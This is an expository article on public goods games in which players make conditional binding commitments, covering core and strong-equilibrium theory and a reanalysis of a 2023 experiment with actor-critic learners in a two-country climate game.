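# Reinforcement learners in public goods games with conditional commitments: cooperation without strong equilibrium

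## Public goods games, group stability and learning agents

In a public goods game, each player can contribute to something that benefits everybody, but each does better by leaving the others to contribute. International climate policy is similar because a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and gets only a fraction of the benefit. One proposed remedy is to let players make binding commitments to contribute before the game begins, on condition that the others do their part.

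In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) gave two neural-network learners the option to make conditional commitments. The learners cooperated more than players do without this option, but they settled about halfway to the best joint result, at outcomes they could have improved on together. This shortfall is puzzling because, in theory, the option makes the best joint result stable even against groups that change their plans jointly.

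### A three-player example

Give three players ten tokens each. Every token that goes into a common pool grows to 1.8 tokens, and the pool pays out equally, so each player gets 0.6 of a token for every token that anyone contributes. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, write the general payoff to player $i$ as

$$\Pi_i = \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j - a_i,$$

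where $a_j$ is player $j$'s contribution, $n$ the number of players and $r$ the multiplier (1.8 here). If players give either all ten tokens or none, these are the possible results:

| Players who contribute | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each non-contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | – | 24 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 1 | −4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. If the other two players both contribute, the third earns 8 by contributing and 12 by holding back. If only one of them contributes, the payoffs are 2 and 6, and if neither does, they are −4 and 0. Holding back is better by 4 in every case because each token contributed costs its owner 1 and returns only 0.6 to them.

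The dilemma exists only when $r$ lies between 1 and $n$, as *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) points out. Below 1 the pool shrinks whatever goes into it, and above $n$ each token more than pays back its own giver. (Zero is the selfish optimum only because everything here is linear. If contributing gets more expensive the more one gives, as in the 2023 experiment, selfish players contribute a little, and that low level plays the part that zero plays in the table.)

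### Stability and efficiency

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The example has exactly one, in which nobody contributes, because anyone who contributes can gain by stopping.

An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. The Nash equilibrium is not Pareto-efficient, because full contribution raises all three players' payoffs from 0 to 8. Full contribution is Pareto-efficient, and so is the outcome in which two players give everything and the third gives nothing, because the third player's 12 is the highest payoff possible in the game and any change would reduce it. These two outcomes differ in *total welfare*, the sum of the payoffs, which is 24 under full contribution and 16 when one player gives nothing.

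An outcome is in the *core* if no group can make all its members better off by its own actions when everyone outside the group contributes only the base-game level (the level in the game without commitments, which is zero here). The lopsided outcome is in the core. A player acting alone can secure 0, and everyone already has more than that. The two contributors can make at most 4 between them without the third player's contribution, and they already have 4. Any group that includes the third player would have to offer that player more than 12, which no group can do. An outcome can therefore be both Pareto-efficient and in the core even though total welfare is a third below the attainable maximum. In this game, the core consists of every outcome in which at least two players give all ten tokens.

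An outcome that maximises total welfare may also lie outside the core. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) considers three countries that differ in climate damage and in the cost of cutting emissions. Country $i$ gains $\beta_i$ from every unit of total cuts and pays $q_i^2/2\gamma_i$ for its own cut $q_i$, with $\beta = (1, 1.5, 2)$ and $\gamma = (2, 1, 1.5)$. Acting independently, the countries cut 2, 1.5 and 3 units, which gives country 1 a payoff of 5.5. Maximising welfare requires cuts of 9, 4.5 and 6.75 units. Country 1 makes the largest cut because its cuts are the cheapest, but it gains the least because it suffers least from climate damage. It pays 20.25 and gains 20.25, leaving a payoff of zero, so it would do better on its own. Heitzig remarks that an ordinary Nash equilibrium with conditional commitments could still support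 this outcome. That looks like a slip, because the article's first theorem implies that such an equilibrium gives every player at least its base-game payoff.

A *strong Nash equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, is a set of strategies from which no group of players can change together so that every member gains. Kapron and Samieefar (2024) observe in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* that, because all the players together count as a group, no other outcome can be better for everyone. They also warn that such equilibria are unlikely to exist outside strict conditions. The token game has none, because all three players would gain by jointly abandoning zero contribution, and at least one player would gain by changing alone from any other set of strategies.

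Many outcomes are in the core because the core test assumes that players outside a deviating group contribute nothing. Under that assumption, a player who deserts full contribution gets 0 instead of 8. In the actual game, the other two players have already chosen to give ten, so the deserter gets 12.

Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider Aumann's requirement too strict, since it counts joint deviations that would themselves fall apart, whereas the *coalition-proof* equilibrium that Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed has to withstand only deviations that the deviating group would stick to. Zero contribution in the token game is coalition-proof without being strong: the three could agree to give ten each, but with nothing to bind them each would then hold back. (Once players can commit conditionally, Heitzig shows, the two concepts essentially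 coincide.)

### Binding oneself before play

A pre-play commitment is a binding restriction that a player places on its own later choices before the game starts. Whether it helps depends on its form, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which both players get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. This is equivalent to a two-player linear public goods game, since cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

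If one player commits unconditionally to cooperating, the other gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it defects. Suppose the first player instead commits to cooperating if, and only if, the other makes the same commitment. The other then gets −1 by making the commitment and at best −2 by refusing, so self-interest favours cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) draws the same contrast but notes that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, probably because a player has to bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour.

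Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two spouses negotiating a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each may hire a flexible lawyer, a tough lawyer or no lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everybody else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does. If both spouses hire one, they cooperate even though they play the game only once.

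Conditional commitments don't always determine a single outcome. If two players each commit to match the other's action, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy the commitments. If one commits to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. Kalai and colleagues avoid these problems by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. In the 2023 experiment, commitments do depend on contributions, and a matching rule selects the largest contributions consistent with everyone's conditions.

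*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitments to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and to Howard's "metagames" of 1971, in which only one player at a time could condition on the other's action. A political example is the US National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which, as Heitzig describes it, states commit to an electoral reform on condition that enough other states do so too.

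Suppose each player in the earlier token game commits to give ten tokens if both others give ten, and nothing otherwise. If one player deserts, the other two give nothing, and the deserter gets 0 instead of 8. Two deserters can make at most 4 combined, instead of 16. Full contribution is now a strong equilibrium, because the commitments make the others stop contributing after a desertion, which the core test only assumed.

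But the same device can also sustain a mediocre outcome. Suppose each player commits to give five tokens if both others give at least five. Everyone then earns 4. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who offers less voids the others' commitments, and a player who offers more doesn't get the others to give more. It is not a strong equilibrium, because two players could agree to give ten each and rise to 5, and all three together could reach 8. Universal refusal to commit is also a Nash equilibrium, since one player's conditional offer has no effect if nobody else makes one. For two players, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough supply of conditional commitments, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself is the result of some equilibrium. The theorem is usually good news because it covers the efficient outcomes, but it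 also covers the wasteful ones. Which equilibrium the players reach then depends on how they reason or learn.

### How a learning agent plays

A reinforcement learner learns what to do by trial and error. After acting, it receives a number, the *reward*, and it becomes more likely to choose actions that have led to high rewards. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It also needs *exploration*, which means sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best, because otherwise it would never discover their rewards.

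A *policy-gradient* method changes the policy directly, in small steps that raise expected reward. In its simplest form, for a game with a single situation, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the neural network, $\pi_\theta(a)$ for the probability that the policy gives to the action $a$ just taken, $\beta$ for the step size, and $\hat{A}$ for how much better the action turned out than expected. The update makes the action more likely if $\hat{A}$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In an *actor-critic* method, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates future reward to provide the expectation used in $\hat{A}$. The 2023 experiment used an actor-critic method called A2C.

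An *independent learner* learns from its own rewards alone and treats the other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. If three of them play the token game and each starts by giving all ten tokens with probability $p$, each can expect a payoff of $8p$. At $p = 0.5$ that is 4, but a learner averages 2 in rounds when it gives and 6 in rounds when it keeps its tokens. Giving earns less than expected and keeping earns more, so the update makes giving rarer.

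Raising a learner's own $p$ changes its expected payoff at a rate of −4, and raising either of the other learners' $p$ changes it at a rate of +6. If all three values rose together, each learner's payoff would increase at a rate of 8. But an independent learner's update includes only the −4, so all three move towards contributing nothing, even though each is improving its own policy.

Experiments with pairs of learners are consistent with the arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues trained independent learners on their prisoner's dilemma using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. On average over ten runs, the learners converged to mutual defection after a few iterations. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), pairs of selfish gradient learners also converge to mutual defection in the iterated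 prisoner's dilemma, even though players meet repeatedly and can react to each other's moves.

The same work found, however, that a whole population of such learners can reach cooperation if their learning rates vary, even though every learner remains selfish and short-sighted. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyzes multi-agent reinforcement learning mathematically and shows that self-interested learners can come to cooperate when they value the future more than immediate temptation.

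The evidence from public goods games proper is more mixed, and much of it concerns Q-learning, a simpler method that keeps a running score for every action in every situation. Zheng and colleagues review a study that placed Q-learners on a grid and gave them information about their neighbours. These learners began to cooperate at a substantially lower value of $r/n$ than players who copy successful neighbours, and they cooperated most when they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. In another study in the review, where players interact in overlapping groups, cooperation jumped abruptly twice as $r/n$ rose, first from none to a moderate level and then to a high one. The rules of the game also matter. In *Multi-agent reinforcement learning in the all-or-nothing public goods game on networks*, Meylahn (2024) proves that agents with a very simple learning rule always end up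 either all contributing or all withholding permanently. Meylahn also finds in simulations that denser networks produce less contribution.

The cooperative results with Q-learners and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma depend on repeated play, which lets players respond to what the others did before. Kalai and colleagues emphasise that conditional commitments can make the same kind of response possible in a game played only once.

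## The conditional commitment mechanism and its stable outcomes

Heitzig set out a mechanism for one-shot public goods games in a 2019 working paper and published it in the journal *Games* in November 2025. Players simultaneously submit *conditional commitment functions* (CCFs) instead of choosing contributions. A CCF is a binding statement of how much a player will contribute at each level of the others' contributions. A fixed rule then uses the CCFs to calculate each player's *liability*, the contribution they must make.

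### From offers to liabilities

Contributions count from the base-game level upwards. If player $i$ would contribute $q_i^0$ without commitments and ends up contributing $q_i$, the extra contribution is $a_i = q_i - q_i^0$. The CCF $c_i$ gives the most that player $i$ agrees to add for every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' extra contributions. It can have any shape, as long as it never falls when the others add more. A profile (one extra contribution for each player) is feasible if nobody has to add more than they agreed to:

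$$F(c) = \{a : a_i \le c_i(a_{-i}) \text{ for all } i\}.$$

The largest feasible profile becomes binding. A feasible profile always exists, because adding nothing is feasible for everyone. There is also a single largest one. If one feasible profile has a higher contribution for player 1 and another has a higher contribution for player 2, we can combine them by taking the larger contribution for each player. Each player's contribution then comes from a profile in which the others contributed no more than they do now. Since CCFs never fall as others contribute more, every player's CCF still allows that contribution, so the combined profile is feasible too.

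Heitzig and colleagues give an example with four countries. Country A passes a law offering to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to ten. Countries B, C and D each pass a law offering to cut eight gigatonnes if the world cuts at least 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 add up to 34 and satisfy every condition, so they become binding without a treaty. Until D passes its law, the other three can cut at most 26, so B and C don't have to cut anything and A has no cuts to match. A country that legislates early therefore doesn't risk having to act alone.

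The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which inspired the mechanism, has the same structure. Each member state passes a law promising its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but the promise takes effect only once the members hold a majority of all electors. This amounts to a CCF with a single step that depends on the members' combined number of electors, not on what any particular state does.

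Heitzig also reconstructs the package deal the G7 struck at its 1978 Bonn summit. In this version, the US limits oil imports if France cuts tariffs, France cuts tariffs if Germany stimulates growth, and Germany stimulates growth if Britain cuts tariffs. Britain cuts tariffs if Japan stimulates growth and reduces its trade surplus, Japan stimulates growth if Canada does, and Canada stimulates growth if the US limits oil imports and brings down inflation. The US promise to bring down inflation and the Japanese promise to reduce the trade surplus are unconditional. The other six concessions form a ring, so if one government backs out, all six lapse.

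The rule has to pick the largest profile because the conditions in the ring would also be consistent with none of the six governments acting. Heitzig considers a reversed rule that selects the smallest profile in which everyone adds at least what their CCF specifies. Under that rule, every equilibrium in step functions ends with nobody adding anything.

The theory mainly uses two types of CCF. A *canonical* CCF is a step function built around a target profile $a^t$. The player adds $a_i^t$ if every other player adds at least their own target, and nothing otherwise. The commitment "ten tokens if both others give ten" in the earlier token game was of this type. An *indifference-curve* CCF is built around a target payoff. At each level of the others' contributions, the player offers the most they can add without falling below that payoff, or nothing if the payoff is out of reach. If another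 player contributes slightly too little, a canonical offer drops to zero, while an indifference-curve offer usually only gets smaller.

(A CCF looks like a best-response function, since both map the others' contributions to one's own. But the best response in the base game is always to add nothing. A CCF is an offer to do more than that.)

### What single players and groups can upset

The theorems assume that contributing more never benefits the player who does it and never hurts the others. By Theorem 1, which considers changes by one player at a time, a profile is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium if and only if it gives every player at least their base-game payoff.

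The "only if" part holds because a player can always submit a CCF that is zero everywhere. That player then adds nothing and, whatever the others add, gets at least the base-game payoff. For the "if" part, suppose everyone submits the canonical CCF through the profile in question. A player who changes their CCF but still meets the others' conditions can alter the outcome only by adding more, which doesn't help them. A player who stops meeting those conditions reduces everyone else's extra contributions to zero, and so gets at most the base-game payoff.

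By Theorem 2, the outcomes of strong Nash equilibria, in which no group can make all its members better off by changing their CCFs together, are exactly the outcomes in the core. If an outcome is outside the core, some group could make all its members better off even if everybody else contributed nothing. Its members can then replace their CCFs with canonical ones that depend only on each other. Outsiders can't contribute less than nothing, so the group does at least as well as it planned, and the original outcome was not a strong Nash equilibrium outcome.

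Now suppose that the outcome is in the core and that everyone has submitted the canonical CCF through it. If a deviating group fails to meet the outsiders' conditions, the outsiders add nothing. The group is then on its own, and by the definition of the core it can't make all its members better off that way. If the group still meets the conditions, the outsiders add what they did before and the members add the same or more. Could all the members gain from adding more together? If they did, no outsider would lose, so the original outcome would not have been Pareto-efficient. (In the detailed version of the theorem, Heitzig makes Pareto efficiency a separate condition, because an outcome can pass the core test without it when some players are indifferent.)

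With two players, the only groups are the single players and the pair, so the core consists of the Pareto-efficient outcomes that leave neither player below the base-game payoff. With three players, the core also depends on what pairs can achieve. In Heitzig's example, three identical firms share a market, and each can cut its output to raise the price for all of them. The cuts are a public good only among the firms, since their customers pay the higher price. Each firm produces 0.75 units in the base game, and joint profit is highest when the cuts add up to 0.75. At that total, no firm loses as long as none cuts more than 0.375. By Theorem 1, it is therefore a Nash outcome for two firms to cut 0.375 each while the third cuts nothing.

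The outcome in which only two firms make cuts is not in the core. Those two earn 1.13 between them but could earn 1.27 by cutting half as much and letting the third firm do as it likes. In the core, no pair cuts more than about 0.656 in total, so each firm has to cut at least 0.094. In the token game, by contrast, the outcome with a single non-contributor is in the core.

If the core is empty, no strong equilibrium exists. Heitzig gives a sufficient condition for the core to be non-empty: each player's payoff is a benefit minus a cost. The cost depends only on the player's own contribution and can take any form, while the benefit depends on a weighted sum of all contributions and rises at a constant or increasing rate. This condition covers linear benefits, as in the token game, but not the common case where each further unit of a public good is worth less than the one before.

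The proof seems to leave out a step. It adds up the payoffs within each group as if members could pay each other, which the core in Theorem 2 doesn't allow. Another theorem in the same article fills the gap and makes the condition look much stricter than necessary. If players take turns submitting indifference-curve CCFs through their favourite available outcome, they reach the core after one round. A favourite always exists if payoffs are continuous and contributions have an upper limit, so the core can't be empty under those conditions.

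### Earlier mechanisms and the claim to be first

In a *program equilibrium*, each player submits a computer program that can read the others' programs before it chooses an action. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to J. V. Howard in 1988 (not the Howard of the metagames) and the formal version to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium even if the players meet only once.

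Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". A program that behaves in the same way but has a different text doesn't count as a copy, so cooperation fails. They study programs that run the opponent's program instead, which makes the wording irrelevant. Heitzig and colleagues describe the equilibria of their mechanism as program equilibria among a restricted class of programs, those that represent CCFs. Wording is irrelevant here too, because a CCF depends only on how much the others contribute. (A canonical CCF is brittle in another way, since a tiny shortfall by one player cancels the whole deal.)

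Theorem 1 closely resembles the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues. Their result holds for any two-player game, whereas Heitzig's holds for any number of players but only for games like public goods games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives a commercial example of conditional commitment. If every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for all.

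In 2009, Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz addressed deviations by groups with *strong mediated equilibrium*. Players can let a mediator move for them, following a published rule that depends on who has signed up. In a strong mediated equilibrium, everyone signs up and no group can gain by doing otherwise. A mediator in the token game could contribute ten tokens on behalf of each player if all three sign up, and nothing if anyone stays out. This would have the same effect as three canonical CCFs. Players who submit CCFs write the conditions themselves, whereas a mediator's rule has to come from its designer or, in later work, a learning algorithm.

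Heitzig describes the new mechanism as apparently the first one-shot mechanism to implement the core in public goods games, meaning that its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the core. That claim is too strong as worded, because Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, had already implemented the core for a single all-or-nothing good such as a streetlight. Heitzig doesn't cite their article.

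In Bagnoli and Lipman's game, everyone pledges money at the same time. If the pledges cover the cost, the streetlight is built. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back. A pledge is therefore a commitment conditional on the total. Say the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Pledges of 0.5 each are a strong equilibrium. Pledges of zero are an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because neither neighbour would pay the full cost alone. Bagnoli and Lipman eliminate such failures by excluding foolish pledges and requiring strategies to survive small mistakes by others. Requiring stability against groups would also eliminate them, since both neighbours would gain by switching to 0.5 together.

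The same game can fail to produce the efficient outcome when there can be more than one light. Suppose two neighbours each value the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7, while one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Building both is efficient, because the second light adds 1.4 in value and costs 1.3. But if the pledges add up to 2.3, one neighbour is paying at least 1.15 and can take back 1. The remaining 1.3 still pays for the first light, so that neighbour saves 1 and loses only 0.7. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this with a game played over several rounds. In a footnote they conjecture, without proof, that one round would be enough if everybody pledged a separate amount for each possible number of lights, which comes close to a CCF with several steps.

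Their streetlight game also falls outside Heitzig's assumptions, because a neighbour gains by paying when their money completes the funding. This comparison therefore leaves a narrower claim, that the CCF mechanism implements the core when contributions can vary in size and nobody ever gains by being the only one to contribute more.

*Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (Maskin, 1978) provides an even earlier precedent for two players. It analyses a game in which every player names an outcome. If all name the same one, it takes effect; otherwise the status quo remains. The strong equilibria produce exactly the Pareto-efficient outcomes that nobody ranks below the status quo. If there are two players and the status quo is the base game, those outcomes are the core. With three players, Maskin's game also supports outcomes outside the core. For example, two of the firms above could cut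 0.375 each while the third cuts nothing, because two firms that broke away would get the status quo rather than a deal of their own.

*A group incentive compatible mechanism yielding core allocations* (1979), by Ehud Kalai, Andrew Postlewaite and John Roberts, may be an even closer precedent, since it deals with strong equilibrium and the core in economies with public goods. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, mentions it as a mechanism that ensures only individually rational outcomes, which leave nobody worse off than they would be alone. If Platt means the outcomes of ordinary Nash equilibrium, Theorem 1 gives the same guarantee, and requiring group stability could still narrow the outcomes to the core. Van Essen and Walker (2015), in *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods*, use strong equilibrium to reach the Lindahl allocations, a more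 specific target in which each person pays a price per unit equal to the value they place on one more unit.

Most of the mechanisms in Platt's survey have several stages, which can allow an outcome outside the core to persist. In one of these games, a player who would suffer if two others formed a group can wait until someone proposes the group, then lure one of them away with a better offer. Because players expect this, nobody proposes the group. Simultaneous CCFs avoid this problem because no player can see a proposal before making an offer.

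### The two-player game

Heitzig and colleagues tested their learners in a game small enough to solve by hand. Two countries each choose a mitigation rate $\mu_i$, the share of their emissions that they cut. Each country produces 1 unit, pays for its own cuts and suffers damage from all remaining emissions:

$$\Pi_i = 1 - 0.3\,\mu_i^2 - 0.18\,(2 - \mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

Raising $\mu_i$ slightly brings country $i$ a benefit of 0.18 per unit and costs it $0.6\mu_i$ per unit, so its best rate is 0.3 whatever the other country does. Substituting $\mu_i = 0.3 + a_i$ gives

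$$\Pi_i = 0.721 + 0.18\,a_j - 0.3\,a_i^2.$$

The terms proportional to $a_i$ cancel because 0.3 is the best selfish choice. In the base game, both countries get 0.721. By Theorem 1, a pair of rates at or above 0.3 is a Nash outcome if neither country gets less than 0.721, that is, if $0.18a_j \ge 0.3a_i^2$ for both. If both add the same amount $a$, the condition becomes $a \le 0.6$, so every common rate from 0.3 to 0.9 is a Nash outcome.

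To find the core, suppose country 2 raises its rate slightly and country 1 raises its own by $t$ times as much. Country 1 gains if $t < 0.3/a_1$, and country 2 gains if $t > a_2/0.3$. Some $t$ satisfies both conditions whenever $a_1a_2 < 0.09$. If $a_1a_2 > 0.09$, both countries can gain by lowering their rates in a suitable ratio. Every core outcome must therefore lie on the curve $a_1a_2 = 0.09$ and leave neither country below 0.721. The only symmetric point on the curve is $a_1 = a_2 = 0.3$, a common rate of 0.6.

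At each end of the core, one country gets no more than its base-game payoff. Setting $0.18a_2 = 0.3a_1^2$ on the curve gives $a_1^3 = 0.054$, so $a_1$ is about 0.378 and $a_2$ about 0.238. At the other end, the values are swapped.

| Mitigation rates | Payoffs | Total | Nash outcome? | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.721 and 0.721 | 1.442 | yes | no |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.736 and 0.736 | 1.472 | yes | no |
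| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.748 and 0.748 | 1.496 | yes | yes |
| 0.678 and 0.538 | 0.721 and 0.772 | 1.493 | yes | yes |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.691 and 0.790 | 1.481 | no | no |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.721 and 0.721 | 1.442 | yes | no |

Both types of CCF can support the common rate of 0.6. With canonical CCFs, each country offers 0.6 if the other's rate is at least 0.6. With indifference-curve CCFs and a target payoff of 0.748, country 1 offers to add $\sqrt{0.6a_2 - 0.09}$ once $a_2$ reaches 0.15, and country 2 makes the same offer with the roles reversed. The two curves meet only where both countries add nothing and where each adds 0.3.

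Total payoff in the core lies between 1.493 and 1.496, so group stability nearly determines how much the countries gain together, but not how they divide it, since either country may end up with the whole gain. Nash stability is much less restrictive. About a quarter of all pairs of rates at or above 0.3 are Nash outcomes, and their total payoffs cover the entire range from 1.442, where cooperation achieves nothing, to 1.496. Even a common rate of 0.9 is a Nash outcome, although both countries then cut three times as much as in the base game and are no better off.

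A learner can therefore settle at a stable outcome that is far from efficient. Suppose that each country has offered a rate of 0.4 if the other does the same. If one country replaces this with the same conditional offer at 0.6, the deal collapses and that country's payoff falls from 0.736 to 0.721. If it keeps the old offer and adds the new one, its payoff doesn't change until the other country responds, and then both payoffs rise to 0.748. A learner that judges each change by its own immediate payoff has no reason to add the new offer. The two countries' payoffs at 0.4 total 1.472, close to the roughly 1.47 that the learners in the 2023 experiment reached.

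## The 2023 experiment with actor-critic learners

The figure of about 1.47 comes from a side experiment in a competition entry. In 2022, the AI institute Mila and the software company Salesforce invited researchers to design negotiation rules for RICE-N, a simulation in which 27 fictitious regions run their economies, trade with each other and warm a shared climate over a century. One track of the competition ranked the rules by their simulated results, another also counted an expert jury's verdict, and a third asked for criticism of the simulation itself. In July 2023, Heitzig and colleagues proposed the conditional commitment mechanism in the jury track. The side experiment, described in an appendix to their entry, tested how the competition's learners handled the mechanism in a much simpler game.

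### A climate model with one decision

The simple game is the two-country one from the previous section. To get it, the team removed almost everything from the climate model. There is no growth, saving or trade, and the temperature depends only on current emissions. For $N$ countries, with a damage parameter $\beta$ and a cost parameter $\gamma$, the payoff to country $i$ is

$$\Pi_i = 1 - \gamma\mu_i^2 - 2\beta\Big(N - \sum_j \mu_j\Big).$$

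A country that considers only its own payoff chooses a rate of $\beta/\gamma$. The best joint rate is $N$ times as high, because all $N$ countries benefit from each cut. Moving from the selfish rate to the joint optimum raises each country's payoff by $(N-1)^2\beta^2/\gamma$.

The team set $N = 2$, $\beta = 0.09$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, which gives the familiar total payoffs of 1.442 without commitments and 1.496 at the optimum. Perfect cooperation is therefore worth 0.054, or just under 4% of what the countries get anyway. (The main text of the entry implies that the game had three players. But with three players and the same parameters, even the base game would yield 1.785, so the reported payoffs must belong to the two-player version.)

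In each period, both agents simultaneously submit one or more offers. An offer is a pair of numbers $(a, \theta)$, which commits the agent to a mitigation rate of at least $a$ if the average rate of all countries is at least $\theta$. The team used averages because they are more realistic than separate conditions for each country, and easier to learn and satisfy.

In the two-player game, an offer $(a, \theta)$ requires a rate of at least $2\theta - a$ from the other country, because the average includes the agent's own rate. The offer (0.6, 0.6) requires 0.6. The offer (0.6, 0.45) requires only 0.3, which the other country would choose without any deal, so the agent offers 0.6 without requiring anything extra in return.

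The mechanism turns each agent's offers into a CCF with one step per offer, then selects the largest combination that satisfies everyone's conditions. Suppose agent 1 offers (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6), while agent 2 offers only (0.4, 0.4). Rates of 0.6 and 0.4 average 0.5, which is too low for agent 1's second offer, so both agents are liable for 0.4. If agent 2 adds (0.6, 0.6), both become liable for 0.6. After learning their liabilities, the agents choose their actual mitigation rates, which must be at least as high as their liabilities.

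One offer of (0.6, 0.6) from each agent is thus enough to make the optimum a strong equilibrium.

### The prescribed learners

Entrants could invent their own negotiation rules but had less freedom with the agents. The competition's white paper, *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022), required every agent to maximise its own long-term reward, so that any improvement would come from the rules rather than from generosity built into the agents. The organisers allowed only two training frameworks because their scoring system supported no others, according to their code page, Mila and Salesforce Research's *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*. They supplied both A2C and PPO learners. Heitzig's team used A2C and reports no results with PPO.

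In the organisers' basic version, a neural network receives information about the agent and the state of the world, including the latest proposals. For each number the agent must choose, the network assigns a probability to every value on a fixed list, and the agent draws one value using those probabilities. If the team kept this design, an agent made separate draws for the action in an offer, the threshold in that offer and its final mitigation rate.

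The basic version also uses a single network for all the regions, with an input that identifies which region is being played. The organisers' training script, Salesforce and Mila's *train_with_warp_drive.py* (2022), assigns every region to this shared policy. Its default settings are 30,000 episodes, 100 copies of the simulation running in parallel and a learning rate of 0.0005. Heitzig and colleagues don't specify their settings. If they kept the defaults, one network played both countries, although each country still earned only its own payoff. Sharing a network probably makes equal outcomes more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

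### About half of the possible gain

Heitzig and colleagues report that the learners "ended up with global period payoffs around 1.47". That is 0.028 above the base game's payoff and 0.026 below the optimum, so the learners achieved about 52% of the possible gain. If the team rounded the payoff to two decimals, the true share could be from 43% to 61%.

The learners had not reached a strong equilibrium, because their total payoff was 1.47 and every outcome in the core has a total payoff between 1.493 and 1.496. Even if 1.47 is an average over many periods or training runs, at least some of the play must have been outside the core, since an average can't be lower than all the values that go into it. The team also concludes that the outcomes were fairly good but not strong Nash equilibria.

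It is less certain how much of the improvement over 1.442 came from the commitments. The team describes the outcomes as significantly better than without negotiations, but 1.442 is a theoretical value for players in equilibrium. There is no figure for A2C learners that trained without the mechanism, and such learners could have earned something else. With the published parameters, the total payoff can be rewritten as

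$$\Pi_1 + \Pi_2 = 1.496 - 0.3\left[(\mu_1 - 0.6)^2 + (\mu_2 - 0.6)^2\right].$$

Only the distance of the two rates from 0.6 matters. Agents that pick their rates at random between 0 and 1 would average 1.440, almost the same as selfish players in equilibrium. Agents that have learned a little and pick at random between 0.2 and 0.7 would average 1.470 without any commitments. With enough training, selfish learners should settle at 0.3, so the commitments remain the likelier explanation. A control run without the mechanism would have shown whether this explanation is correct.

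### Three readings of 1.47

Under this formula, a total payoff is weak evidence of behaviour. The pairs of rates that yield 1.47 form a circle of radius about 0.29 around the optimum, and averages over different periods add more possibilities. The three patterns below are calculations from the published parameters, not results the team reported.

| Mitigation rates | Total payoff | Total emissions |
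|---|---|---|
| Both 0.4 in every period | 1.472 | 1.2 |
| Both 0.8 in every period | 1.472 | 0.4 |
| Both 0.6 in half of the periods, both 0.3 in the rest | 1.469 | 1.1 on average |

For comparison, total emissions are 1.4 in the base game and 0.8 at the optimum. In the first pattern, the agents agree to cut emissions too little. In the second, they agree to cut too much and emit only half the optimal amount. In the third, they find the best agreement but make it only every other time.

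The observations from the experiment don't point to just one of these patterns. The team noticed that exploration sometimes led agents to settle on more mitigation than was optimal, as in the second pattern. But they also tried changes to the mechanism and rewards that tended to raise mitigation, which would have helped only if mitigation was too low in other runs. The figure of 1.47 could be an average over runs with too much mitigation and runs with too little.

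The third pattern could arise from exploration alone. Suppose each agent makes a single offer and has learned that (0.6, 0.6) is best, but still draws both numbers at random from its policy. The deal then depends on four draws. If each draw has an 85% chance of being 0.6, and any other value cancels the deal, the agents reach agreement in 52% of periods and their total payoff averages 1.47. Their average payoff would then look like partial cooperation, even though their most probable offers would form a strong equilibrium.

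Randomness in the final mitigation rates would also lower the average, because a liability is only a minimum. Two agents liable for 0.6 that pick their actual rates at random between 0.6 and 1 would average 1.464.

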